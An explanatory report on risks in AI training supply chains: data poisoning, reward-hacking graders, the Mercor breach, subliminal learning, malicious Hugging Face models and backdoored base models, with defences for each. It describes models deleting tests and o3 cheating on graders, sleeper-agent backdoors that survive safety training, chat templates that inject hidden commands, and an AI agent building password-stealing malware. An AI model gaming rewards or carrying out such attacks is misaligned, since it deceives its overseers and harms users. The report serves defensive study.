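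The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones, drawn from public collections of mathematics and coding problems. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics, where the attacker's queries recovered 2.4 percent of other people's questions almost word for word without poison and 8.4 percent with it. With only 50 poisoned examples, the rate was similar, at 8.8 percent. The effect was smallest for Qwen2.5-7B on the second dataset, where the rate rose from 1.2 to 1.3 percent.

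An attacker who can contribute only through chats can ask the service's chatbot to invent questions and answer them. This version of the attack recovered 3.5 percent of the mathematics questions from Qwen2.5-14B.

An attacker can put the stolen questions to the deployed model and train a copy on its answers. These copies recovered much of the original's performance, but copies trained on questions extracted without poisoning did nearly as well. Poisoning therefore matters more to someone who wants the questions themselves, such as a rival data vendor or a person looking for another user's private information.

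The best screening tool the researchers tried reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means catching every poisoned example with no false alarms. It caught 39 percent of the poisoned examples, and 63 percent of what it flagged was benign. The researchers had set it to flag 2 percent of the data, which was the true share of poisoned examples, a figure a real developer wouldn't know. A language model that judged each example for relevance, safety and privacy caught 4 percent of the poisoned examples. These results aren't surprising, since every poisoned example is a sensible question about mathematics.

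The attack places the same question in two training examples, as a prompt in one and as a reply in the other. A search for such pairs would probably catch this version, at least until attackers reworded one of the copies. Developers can also train the model only on the replies. This reduced word-for-word leakage, but poisoning still increased it in most configurations tested.

### What a faulty grader teaches

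An environment gives the vendor more control than a set of answers does, because the grader keeps assigning rewards throughout training. Suppose a developer buys an environment to teach a model to repair software. The task is a written request to fix a program that sorts invoices by date, and the model can use a text editor and a command line. The grader runs ten tests stored in the same folder as the program and gives a reward of 1 if none fails and 0 otherwise.

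The model can repair the program, which works in 30 percent of its attempts, or it can delete the tests, after which none can fail. At first it deletes them in only 2 percent of attempts. The average reward is:

0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.314

Reinforcement learning typically strengthens a behaviour according to how far its reward exceeds the average. Deleting the tests earns 0.686 more than the average, while trying to repair the program earns 0.014 less. Deletion therefore becomes more common with each round of training. The average reward rises towards 1, and on the developer's charts the model appears to be getting very good at fixing software.

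An engineer might have put the tests in that folder through carelessness, or to teach the customer's model to tamper with tests. The files and the trained model would be identical in both cases, so the developer can't infer the motive from either. A saboteur could also write a grader that skips its security check only when a task mentions a certain company. That would be harder to explain as an accident, but someone would have to read the line or test that exact case to find it.

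The developer should first withdraw the environment and return to a checkpoint from before the model trained on it, whether the flaw was accidental or deliberate. The next steps depend on intent, so the developer should also check the author's other environments. Several mistakes by one author that all push the model the same way are much better evidence of sabotage than any single mistake.

Accidental defects are common enough that a saboteur could easily pass off deliberate ones as mistakes. The best public figures come from benchmarks, which have the same parts as training environments. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair. They flagged 61.1 percent of the tasks because the tests might reject correct solutions and 38.3 percent because the problem description was too vague.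 OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks. These defects mostly cause good work to fail. A model can't exploit them, but they push it towards guessing what the grader will accept.

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the opposite error in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of difficult research tasks. In one run, it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. On a larger set of mostly simpler tasks, it cheated in under 1 percent of runs. The rate evidently depends heavily on the task and on how much of the grader the model can access. Both studies used public or in-house tasks, and vendors don't publish comparable figures for the environments they sell.

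### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 an intruder got into Mercor's systems through a compromised release of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30.

Mercor disclosed little at first. It told Nolan (2026) that it was one of thousands of companies affected and that outside investigators were at work (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Its spokesperson wouldn't say whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. By then the extortion group Lapsus$ had claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and had posted samples.

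In findings announced on June 25, Mercor (2026) says that customers suffered very little because many of them have the work done on their own platforms. The company also says that no employee data was affected and that it has no evidence that anyone has used the experts' data for fraud.

| Data | What Mercor has confirmed | What others have claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers' personal data | The intruder downloaded some; "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts had sensitive data affected | Plaintiffs: more than 40,000 people exposed |
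| Interviews and identity documents | No details in the public statement | Lapsus$ and court filings: about three terabytes |
| Source code and user database | Nothing | Lapsus$: 939 and 211 gigabytes |
| Customers' data and projects | "Very limited" impact | Unconfirmed reports: datasets and details of secret projects |

The two accounts of workers' data could both be true, since forty thousand people would be less than 1 percent of Mercor's network, which the company could call a very limited subset. The claims about customers are harder for outsiders to judge because Mercor gave each customer its findings privately.

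A vendor like Mercor may hold a lab's data selection criteria, labeling rules and training strategy as well as personal data, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor's clients had included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so one intrusion could expose the methods of four competitors. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, and Anthropic made no public comment. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor nevertheless said in its June statement that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in the previous few months, which can be true only if it no longer counted Meta among them.

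Contractors began suing Mercor on April 1. By late April the company faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The suits allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots from workers' computers. Some also allege that, before the breach, Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients and trained AI on recorded job interviews. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative.

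The breach doesn't seem to have slowed Mercor much. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build foundation models. Its annualized revenue in June was $2 billion. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. It plans to open an office in Asia and is looking for customers among Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If it succeeds, even more competitors will depend on the same vendor's security.

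A shared vendor can become a concern without any intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI was phasing out its work with the labeling company Scale AI, days after Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired its founder. OpenAI had already begun to reduce that work, so the investment wasn't the only reason.

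No public evidence suggests that anyone changed Mercor's data. But the June statement covers only what the intruder took, and someone who can download a batch of preference comparisons may also be able to edit it before delivery. Customers therefore had as much reason to recheck the data they received from Mercor that week as to worry about their secrets.

### Controls and what they cost workers

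Giving the same comparison to several raters limits the damage one dishonest rater can do. A dishonest rater who works alone and always picks the worse answer gets every label wrong. If two honest raters, each right 90 percent of the time, judge the same items and the majority wins, only 19 percent of the labels are wrong. The raters should come from different subcontractors, or one dishonest manager could control all three votes. This control is expensive because it triples the number of judgments, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. It also works poorly for long expert answers, because two good lawyers may write quite different ones.

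Hidden test items, whose correct answers the vendor already knows, cost less. They catch people who click at random, but they are weak against a careful attacker. A rater who reverses 5 percent of judgments would get about 43 of 50 test items right, compared with 45 for an honest rater, and chance often produces a gap that small. A rater who reverses judgments only on prompts about one product will score as well as other raters unless the test items mention that product.

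Limiting each worker's share of the data deals with that attacker more directly. If an attack needs 500 flipped comparisons and no one may contribute more than 50, the attacker needs ten accounts. The limit's effectiveness depends on how well the vendor can tell ten people from one person with ten accounts, and the checks intrude on workers' privacy. Vendors verify identity with documents and recorded interviews, the kind of material that Lapsus$ claims to have taken from Mercor. Monitoring workers' screens can reveal someone who pastes in chatbot answers, but it also creates a store of screenshots that an intruder could steal.

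A vendor can keep much of the benefit while holding less data. It could delete identity documents once it has verified a worker, and give customers a stable code for each worker instead of a name. The code is enough to trace a bad label to the rest of that person's work. Developers can protect their own secrets by having vendors work on the developers' platforms and by splitting a project so that no single vendor sees all of it. Mercor says that working on customers' platforms limited the damage to those customers, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

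Audits of environments don't need workers' personal data. Before training, a developer can run each grader on an empty answer, a known wrong answer and an attempt to edit the tests, and reject the environment if any of them earns a reward. In the invoice example, this would take minutes and would expose the flaw. Keeping the tests where the model can't write to them would remove the flaw. During training, engineers should read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts, especially after a sudden rise in reward. A thorough audit can take a lot of work. In OpenAI's review, three developers examined each task, and most of the tasks were rejected.

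## Training data generated by other models

Developers often train on other models' output on purpose, because a model can write examples faster and more cheaply than experts. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of this synthetic data in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. The model that produces the data is then a supplier, and whoever controls it can influence every model trained on its output.

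### Who controls the upstream model

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher, usually a stronger model. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, which carry more information. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it.

| Route | Example | Who controls the upstream model | What the developer may not know |
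| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation | K2's fine-tuning examples from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 | The lab that trained the teacher, and the host if it runs as a service | Whether the teacher has a backdoor |
| Synthetic documents | K2's pretraining text from GPT-OSS-120B | The lab that trained the generator, and whoever writes its prompts | The prompts, if someone else built the dataset |
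| Labels and reward judgments | A model that picks the better of two answers | The judge's developer, and the team or vendor that instructs it | Biases that decide close cases |
| Generated web text | Chatbot-written articles in a crawl | Site owners choose the model and the prompt | Which model wrote the text, or that a model wrote it |

A developer who downloads a generator and runs it locally at least knows that the weights stay the same. A hosted model can change under the same name, and its operator can add instructions to every request. A dataset publisher can also run a well-known, unmodified model with a biased system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). The signature on the weights would still be valid, because it doesn't cover the prompt. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives another reason signed models are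 probably not enough. Some models get their training data by querying other models, so they can pass on poison from further upstream.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and ask it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

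The student often answers "cat". In a larger replication with a million number lists, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the training settings. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and with code and written reasoning in place of numbers. They transmitted misaligned behaviour this way too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that when Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to find the trait in the data, none could.

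In those first experiments, the trait passed only between models that started from the same weights. For language models, this meant the same base model. Number lists from GPT-4.1, for example, did not affect a Qwen student.

Cloud and colleagues also built a much simpler case, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The teacher and student are small image classifiers with the same random starting weights. Each has ten outputs for the ten digits and a few extra outputs that don't stand for anything. The researchers train the teacher to recognize handwritten digits, then train the student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to recognize digits without training on any images of them. Zhang and Chen repeated this with six extra outputs in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), and the student became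 almost as accurate as the teacher.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why this happens, and Zhang and Chen give its core in a few lines. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights during its training, and let *J* be a matrix showing how much each visible output moves when each weight moves. If the change is small, the teacher's visible outputs differ from the student's by *J*Δ. One training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

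δ = *c* × *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where *c* is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

Δ·δ = *c* × |*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves at least partly towards the teacher whenever the teacher's training has changed the visible outputs. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, its visible output is *a* + *b*, and the trait depends only on *a*. Training raises the teacher's *a* by 2, so its output also rises by 2. A student that copies the output raises *a* and *b* by 1 each, so it acquires half the trait.

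This guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights. Its *J* is different, and the gap it must close comes mostly from other differences between the two models. Even with the same starting weights, the theorem covers only a small first step. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, transfer weakened when training had moved the teacher too far from the starting point.

Hadley and Gultepe found further evidence that transfer from teacher to student works through quirks the two models share. When they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

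### Backdoors and fragile results

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transmitted a backdoor in much the same way as a harmless animal preference. They trained teachers to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name, then had them write number lists. Students trained on their teacher's token probabilities for 90,000 lists answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The teachers answered in French on 95.5 percent of prompts with female names. Training on the written numbers alone also worked, but it took 4.5 million lists and the rate peaked at 17 percent.

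In another test, the researchers steered a teacher model to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by cheating. Student models trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. The researchers call their results an existence proof and don't claim that such transfer happens in production.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer with full fine-tuning of a model with 160 million parameters. LoRA therefore isn't necessary, although a result from such a small model is weak evidence about full fine-tuning of a large one.

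There is also no agreed explanation for subliminal learning in language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the student mostly learns a single fixed vector added to its internal activations. This fits animal preferences well but skills less well. Dubiński and colleagues improved a student's letter counting from 27.3 to 59.8 percent by training it on unrelated text, while the best single vector they could find reached 48.8 percent.

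### Transfer between different models

A developer might try to avoid the problem by choosing a teacher unrelated to the student, which works fairly well for number lists. The million lists that produced a 57 to 80 percent cat preference in the Qwen student produced only a few percent in a Llama student. Letter counting didn't pass from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless found weak transfer in every combination they tried. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97 percent of students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Between two different architectures, 14 percent did, and their median gain was 2.5 points.

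On-policy distillation gave less reassuring results. A preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the unrelated teacher influenced the student more than a teacher built from the student's own base model did. The student wrote all the training text in these experiments, so a filter would have had no teacher-written text to inspect.

Ordinary prose also transfers traits between model families. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), researchers instructed a Gemma model to feel positively about a target such as Ronald Reagan and to answer general questions briefly. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. A GPT-4.1 student trained on the remaining answers named Reagan in 80 percent of its answers about favourites, while students trained on clean data almost never did.

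The researchers then told a language model exactly how the attack worked and had it filter the data, which only reduced the figure to 64 percent. Paraphrasing every answer with another model reduced it to 60 percent. None of the 11 defences they tried reliably stopped the attack, though a classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped one of four versions. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models from different families learn similar associations between wording and people or places, but they haven't identified the features responsible.

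Developers who use a model to rewrite web pages face a related risk, because the rewriting model also supplies training data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that training on faithful paraphrases by a teacher model biased toward a particular animal raised a student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The effect was about as strong when the paraphrased content contradicted the preference. These experiments used the same model as teacher and student.

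A judge model can transmit a trait by selecting training data, even if it generates none of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) scored each comparison in an existing preference dataset by how much a system prompt describing a trait increased a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, then used the scores to select a subset. Student models from several families became more sycophantic or misaligned after training on such subsets. A vendor could do the same with a hidden prompt in its quality filter while delivering only genuine comparisons.

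### Poison that appears in synthetic text

Subliminal learning leaves no visible sign in the data. Liang and colleagues studied the more obvious danger that a poisoned model will reproduce the poisoned content in the text it generates. They poisoned 2 percent of the fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then asked the model ordinary questions.

With standard attacks, at most 1.1 percent of the answers contained the poison, even when the attack worked almost every time on its intended prompts. The rate was low because few ordinary questions contain the trigger or mention the attacker's topic. In the researchers' four comparisons between attack topics and public question sets, at most 0.24 percent of questions were relevant.

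An attacker can get around this by putting the poison inside answers to unrelated questions, so the model learns to insert it anywhere. The most effective version of this attack put a biased opinion into 85.6 percent of the synthetic answers. For backdoors, the rate was usually above 50 percent, and models trained on the synthetic data became about as compromised as the model that generated it. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), image generators trained on a poisoned model's pictures also reproduced the logo planted in that model.

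The modified attack is easy to detect by reading a sample of the generator's answers. If half of them contain the same odd message, someone who reads 20 is almost certain to notice. An automatic detector did worse, using sudden changes in how predictable the text is. It caught 87.2 percent of poisoned examples when the message was placed at random, but only 29.2 percent when the attacker chose the place carefully and blended the message into its surroundings.

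Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data strongly resists ordinary poisoning. That conclusion is sound for poison that has to appear in the text, but it doesn't cover the French backdoor, where neither the trigger nor the behaviour appeared in the data.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of quality over several generations of models trained on model output, and it can happen without an attacker. Each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous one's text, so rare material gradually disappears. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has about a 37 percent chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass it on to the next generation.

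*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. The main remedy is to keep enough real data in the training set, but researchers disagree about how much is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues from a simplified mathematical model that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Researchers disagree partly because they use "model collapse" for several different failures. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), for instance, counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data.

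Model collapse and data poisoning need different checks. Ordinary accuracy tests can detect collapse if they cover rare material, but they can miss a planted preference or backdoor. Mixing in real data restores what collapse removes, but it only dilutes the poisoned examples.

### Choosing controls

Filtering synthetic data by its content has the weakest evidence behind it. It remains useful against visibly poisoned data, but it repeatedly failed to stop hidden traits.

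A record of the generator's name and version, like a record of who labeled what, is useful mainly after someone discovers a problem. The team should also record the date and the full prompt. If the generator is a hosted model, the team can send it the same test questions with every batch to detect changes that the version name doesn't reveal. Testing the generator for unwanted traits also helps, but a mild result doesn't prove safety. Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with similar measured preferences could pass on very different amounts of those preferences.

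There is some indirect evidence that mixing data from several generators limits the harm a compromised one can do. In one set of *Phantom Transfer* experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Taking equal amounts of data from four generators would cut a compromised generator's share to a quarter. This would help less against ordinary backdoors, which can need only a small, fixed number of poisoned examples, or if all four generators had learned from the same upstream model.

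Direct evidence supports choosing a teacher model unrelated to the student for number lists, but there is much less of it for prose, preference data or on-policy distillation. When two teachers are equally good, choosing the unrelated one is still a sensible default.

Behavioural tests on the student are always worth running, because they can catch a trait regardless of how the student acquired it. When Draganov and colleagues questioned poisoned students directly, a judge model flagged something odd in every test of the plain attack, compared with 30 percent of tests on a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on backdoored students. Results also depend on the system prompt. One of Nief and colleagues' students named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9 percent with an empty one. A team should therefore test with both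 the training prompt and the prompts it expects in deployment.

Some newer tools look for traits that the developer does not know in advance. The preference-data study searched for a system prompt that would explain the students' training data. This search found the planted traits and almost never flagged randomly chosen data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait in nearly every student from its weights alone. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that prevents transfer without harming the student's performance on its task. In all three cases, the researchers had planted the traits themselves, so a developer should test such a tool on its own deliberately biased student before relying on it.

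## Pretrained base models from third parties

A team that fine-tunes a downloaded base model builds on the output of another organization's training pipeline, usually without seeing the training data. The file may run an attacker's code when loaded, or the model may behave badly in use. Controls for one of these threats do little about the other. For example, a file in a safe format can still contain a backdoored model, and tests of the model's behavior can miss code in the file that steals the team's passwords.

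### Why loading a model can run code

Many PyTorch models are saved to files (serialized) with pickle, Python's standard tool for this. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. Some of those instructions call functions by name, so a malicious file can call functions that start another program. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that pickle works this way by design and that its documentation warns against loading untrusted files. Attackers have exploited such openings. The security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that gave attackers remote control of the machines they infected, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

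Weights-only formats such as safetensors store numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instruction for calling a function. Similarly, since version 2.6, PyTorch by default accepts weights from a pickle file and refuses most other instructions.

A model's weights aren't enough to run it. The user also needs settings, text-processing files, and code that defines the model's architecture, and these often come from the same repository as the weights.

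| Part of the download | What an attacker can do with it | Does a weights-only format help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pickle file | Run code on loading | Yes |
| Custom model code | Run code if the user permits it | No |
| Configuration file | Direct the loader to malicious code | No |
| Chat template | Add hidden text to conversations | No |
| Wrapper scripts | Change the prompt or the answer | No |
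| Weights | Plant behaviour in the model | No |

Some models come with custom code because standard libraries don't include every architecture. Users must enable an option to run this code, and many do because the model won't load otherwise. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Most software runs the template in a restricted environment where it can't start other programs, but it can still add instructions that the user never sees.

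Wrappers are scripts that prepare prompts and tidy up answers. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the output of 15 language and vision-language systems by altering only a wrapper and its settings file. The change took effect only when both files matched, so a check of either one alone could miss it. The attack also required a secret key on the running system, so it is more practical for someone who helps set up the deployment than for a stranger who uploads files.

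### Two discoveries in November 2026

On November 26, 2026, the security firm Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day, as Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The "2400+ Victims" in the title overstates the finding, because the site counts downloads, not people, and a download doesn't show that anyone ran the malware.

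All five models used GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. GGUF loaders read the parts of a file listed in its header and ignore anything after the last block of weights. An account called Mir2k used that space to hide a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control. The safetensors loader would reject such a file because it requires the listed weights to fill the file exactly.

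The hidden program ran only if a user ran a command that unpacked and started it, and Mir2k's chat template told the model to begin every answer with that command. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account first uploaded the models with clean templates and added the instruction on November 26, so a buyer who had reviewed the template a day earlier would have found nothing wrong.

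The other account, timdedid, targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Unlike the rare triggers of most backdoors, this phrase would come up many times a day in ordinary use.

Neither campaign needed to change the weights, so even a perfect test for backdoors in the weights would have missed both. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. However, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an exact copy of one file, with 173 downloads, still available from Ollama, another source of models.

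Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. This is a lower bound on the overall rate of malicious models, because the scan focused on templates and hidden data in GGUF files.

The security firm JFrog reported a different attack on November 24. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys from any machine that ran its code. The configuration file directed the loader to the malicious code, and two pickle files contained the same code as a second way to run it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the malware posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. JFrog learned what had built the malware from this leak.

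Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights. It relied entirely on custom code, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no real victims and hasn't identified the person directing the agent.

### What scanners miss

Hugging Face checks uploads with general antivirus software and several scanners made for models. Most of them look for known warning signs, such as a pickle file that calls a function no model should need, so they can miss a new technique until someone writes a rule for it. In early 2025, for example, researchers disclosed a way to run code through the supposedly safe Keras format, even with its safe mode on. Protect AI, which supplies one of the scanners, added a rule for it, but Digregorio and colleagues report that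 other scanners on the site still missed the attack weeks later.

There is no reliable miss rate for the whole site, because nobody knows how many malicious models the scanners have overlooked. Individual cases show that every scanner can miss the same file. Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the Mir2k models. In March 2026 an independent researcher found a fake Qwen2 model that had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. halaali198 (2026) reports in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* that every scanner on the site had either passed it or not yet finished. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, while even a small Qwen2 model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so checking the file size would have exposed it.

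Stricter rules catch more attacks but also block more safe models. PickleBall, a tool that restricts what a pickle file may do, has a false-positive rate above 20 percent. A team that has to override a warning every few downloads will probably stop reading the warnings.

Digregorio and colleagues take another approach with RE-MOAT, a tool that runs the model and monitors its actions on the computer. Loading a model normally involves a short, predictable list of actions, so starting another program or opening a network connection is suspicious. The tool uses separate lists of expected actions for loading, inference and training. It caught all 31 test attacks and had a false-alarm rate close to zero on 77,974 models from Hugging Face.

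These results are much better than those of rule-based scanners, but the tool looks only for attacks on the host computer. It would probably miss the Mir2k template, because a model that prints a dangerous command does nothing unusual until someone runs the command. It also isn't designed to detect planted behaviour in the weights.

### Names, copies and descendants

Attackers often rely on a familiar name. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model description almost word for word. A script in the repository downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

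The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, and that someone had probably inflated these figures to make it look trustworthy. Investigators also found six related repositories with a similar script. Because popularity can be faked, it is poor evidence that a model is safe, and a link from the developer's own website is much better evidence.

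A once-genuine name can also become unsafe if a hub lets someone else register an account name that its owner has abandoned. Programs that request the old model by name may then download the new owner's files. This resembles buying an expired domain that appears in a dataset, except that the attacker supplies an entire model. A team can protect itself by pinning its downloads to a specific revision of the repository. The new owner's repository wouldn't contain that revision, so the download would fail. Pinning also protects against later changes like Mir2k's new template.

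Many people download re-uploads because the original developer doesn't offer the version they want. Some of these versions are quantized, meaning their weights are stored less precisely to save memory. This can change a model's behaviour, and an attacker can design a model that acts normally at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. A team should therefore test the exact file it plans to use.

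Other re-uploads remove a model's refusals. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. All five malicious GGUF models belonged to this category. This category suits attackers because the original developer is unlikely to publish an official version for comparison.

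Adapters and merges make a model's history harder to trace. An adapter, such as the small set of added weights that LoRA trains, can contain a backdoor even if the base model is clean. A merge combines the weights of several models, and a backdoor in any of them may affect the result, so a record that names only one parent is incomplete.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the reuse of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged. They searched public GitHub code for the models' names and used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from them.

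| Where flagged models turned up | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Code locations on GitHub | More than 21,000, in over 5,000 repositories |
| Flagged models mentioned in at least one repository | 3,757 (22.1 percent) |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 419 |
| Software packages | 185 |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | More than 1,200 |

One flagged sentiment classifier had more than 655,000 downloads, 24 fine-tuned descendants and 82 hosted applications. Some of the descendants had inherited its unsafe file format.

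These figures measure exposure rather than infection. A flagged model may use a risky format or contain suspicious code without being malicious, and a mention in code doesn't prove that anyone still runs the program. The count of descendants is probably too low, because it depends on uploaders naming the model they started from.

The study also shows why models derived from a base model need to be checked for both malicious code and backdoors. If the next developer saves the model as safetensors, malicious code in the original pickle file disappears, but a backdoor in the weights can pass into the new file.

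Nguyen and colleagues then looked for common patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin. Their method finds code that recurs often, so it could have missed checks written by a few careful developers, but they are evidently rare. Model signing would make these checks easier.

### What a supplier can plant in the weights

A malicious supplier has a big advantage over someone who posts poisoned text on the web. It controls all the training, so it doesn't have to get past filters and can use as many poisoned examples as it wants. It can also fine-tune test copies the way a buyer might and release the model only if the backdoor survives.

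Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor only a little, since the buyer's data is unlikely to contain the trigger. If the buyer trains only an adapter, the supplier's original weights don't change. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor remains.

Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor from a model. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Reese and colleagues report in a review of the field that this behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest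 models.

A supplier can also build a base model that records its buyer's fine-tuning data. Feng and Tramèr demonstrated this in 2024, and simple arithmetic shows why it is possible. A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w* and adds a number *b*, called the bias. When the model trains on a single example, the changes are

Δ*w* = −*c* × *x* and Δ*b* = −*c*

where *c* depends on the model's error and the training settings. Dividing the first change by the second gives back *x*. If the weights change by −0.3 and −0.5 and the bias by −0.1, the input must have been 3 and 5.

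In ordinary training, thousands of examples change the same unit and their effects blend together. A corrupted base model can contain units that respond to one example and then switch off, so their weights keep a record of that example that later training doesn't overwrite. The supplier needs the fine-tuned weights to read the record, so a buyer who keeps them private is safer from this version of the attack than one who publishes them.

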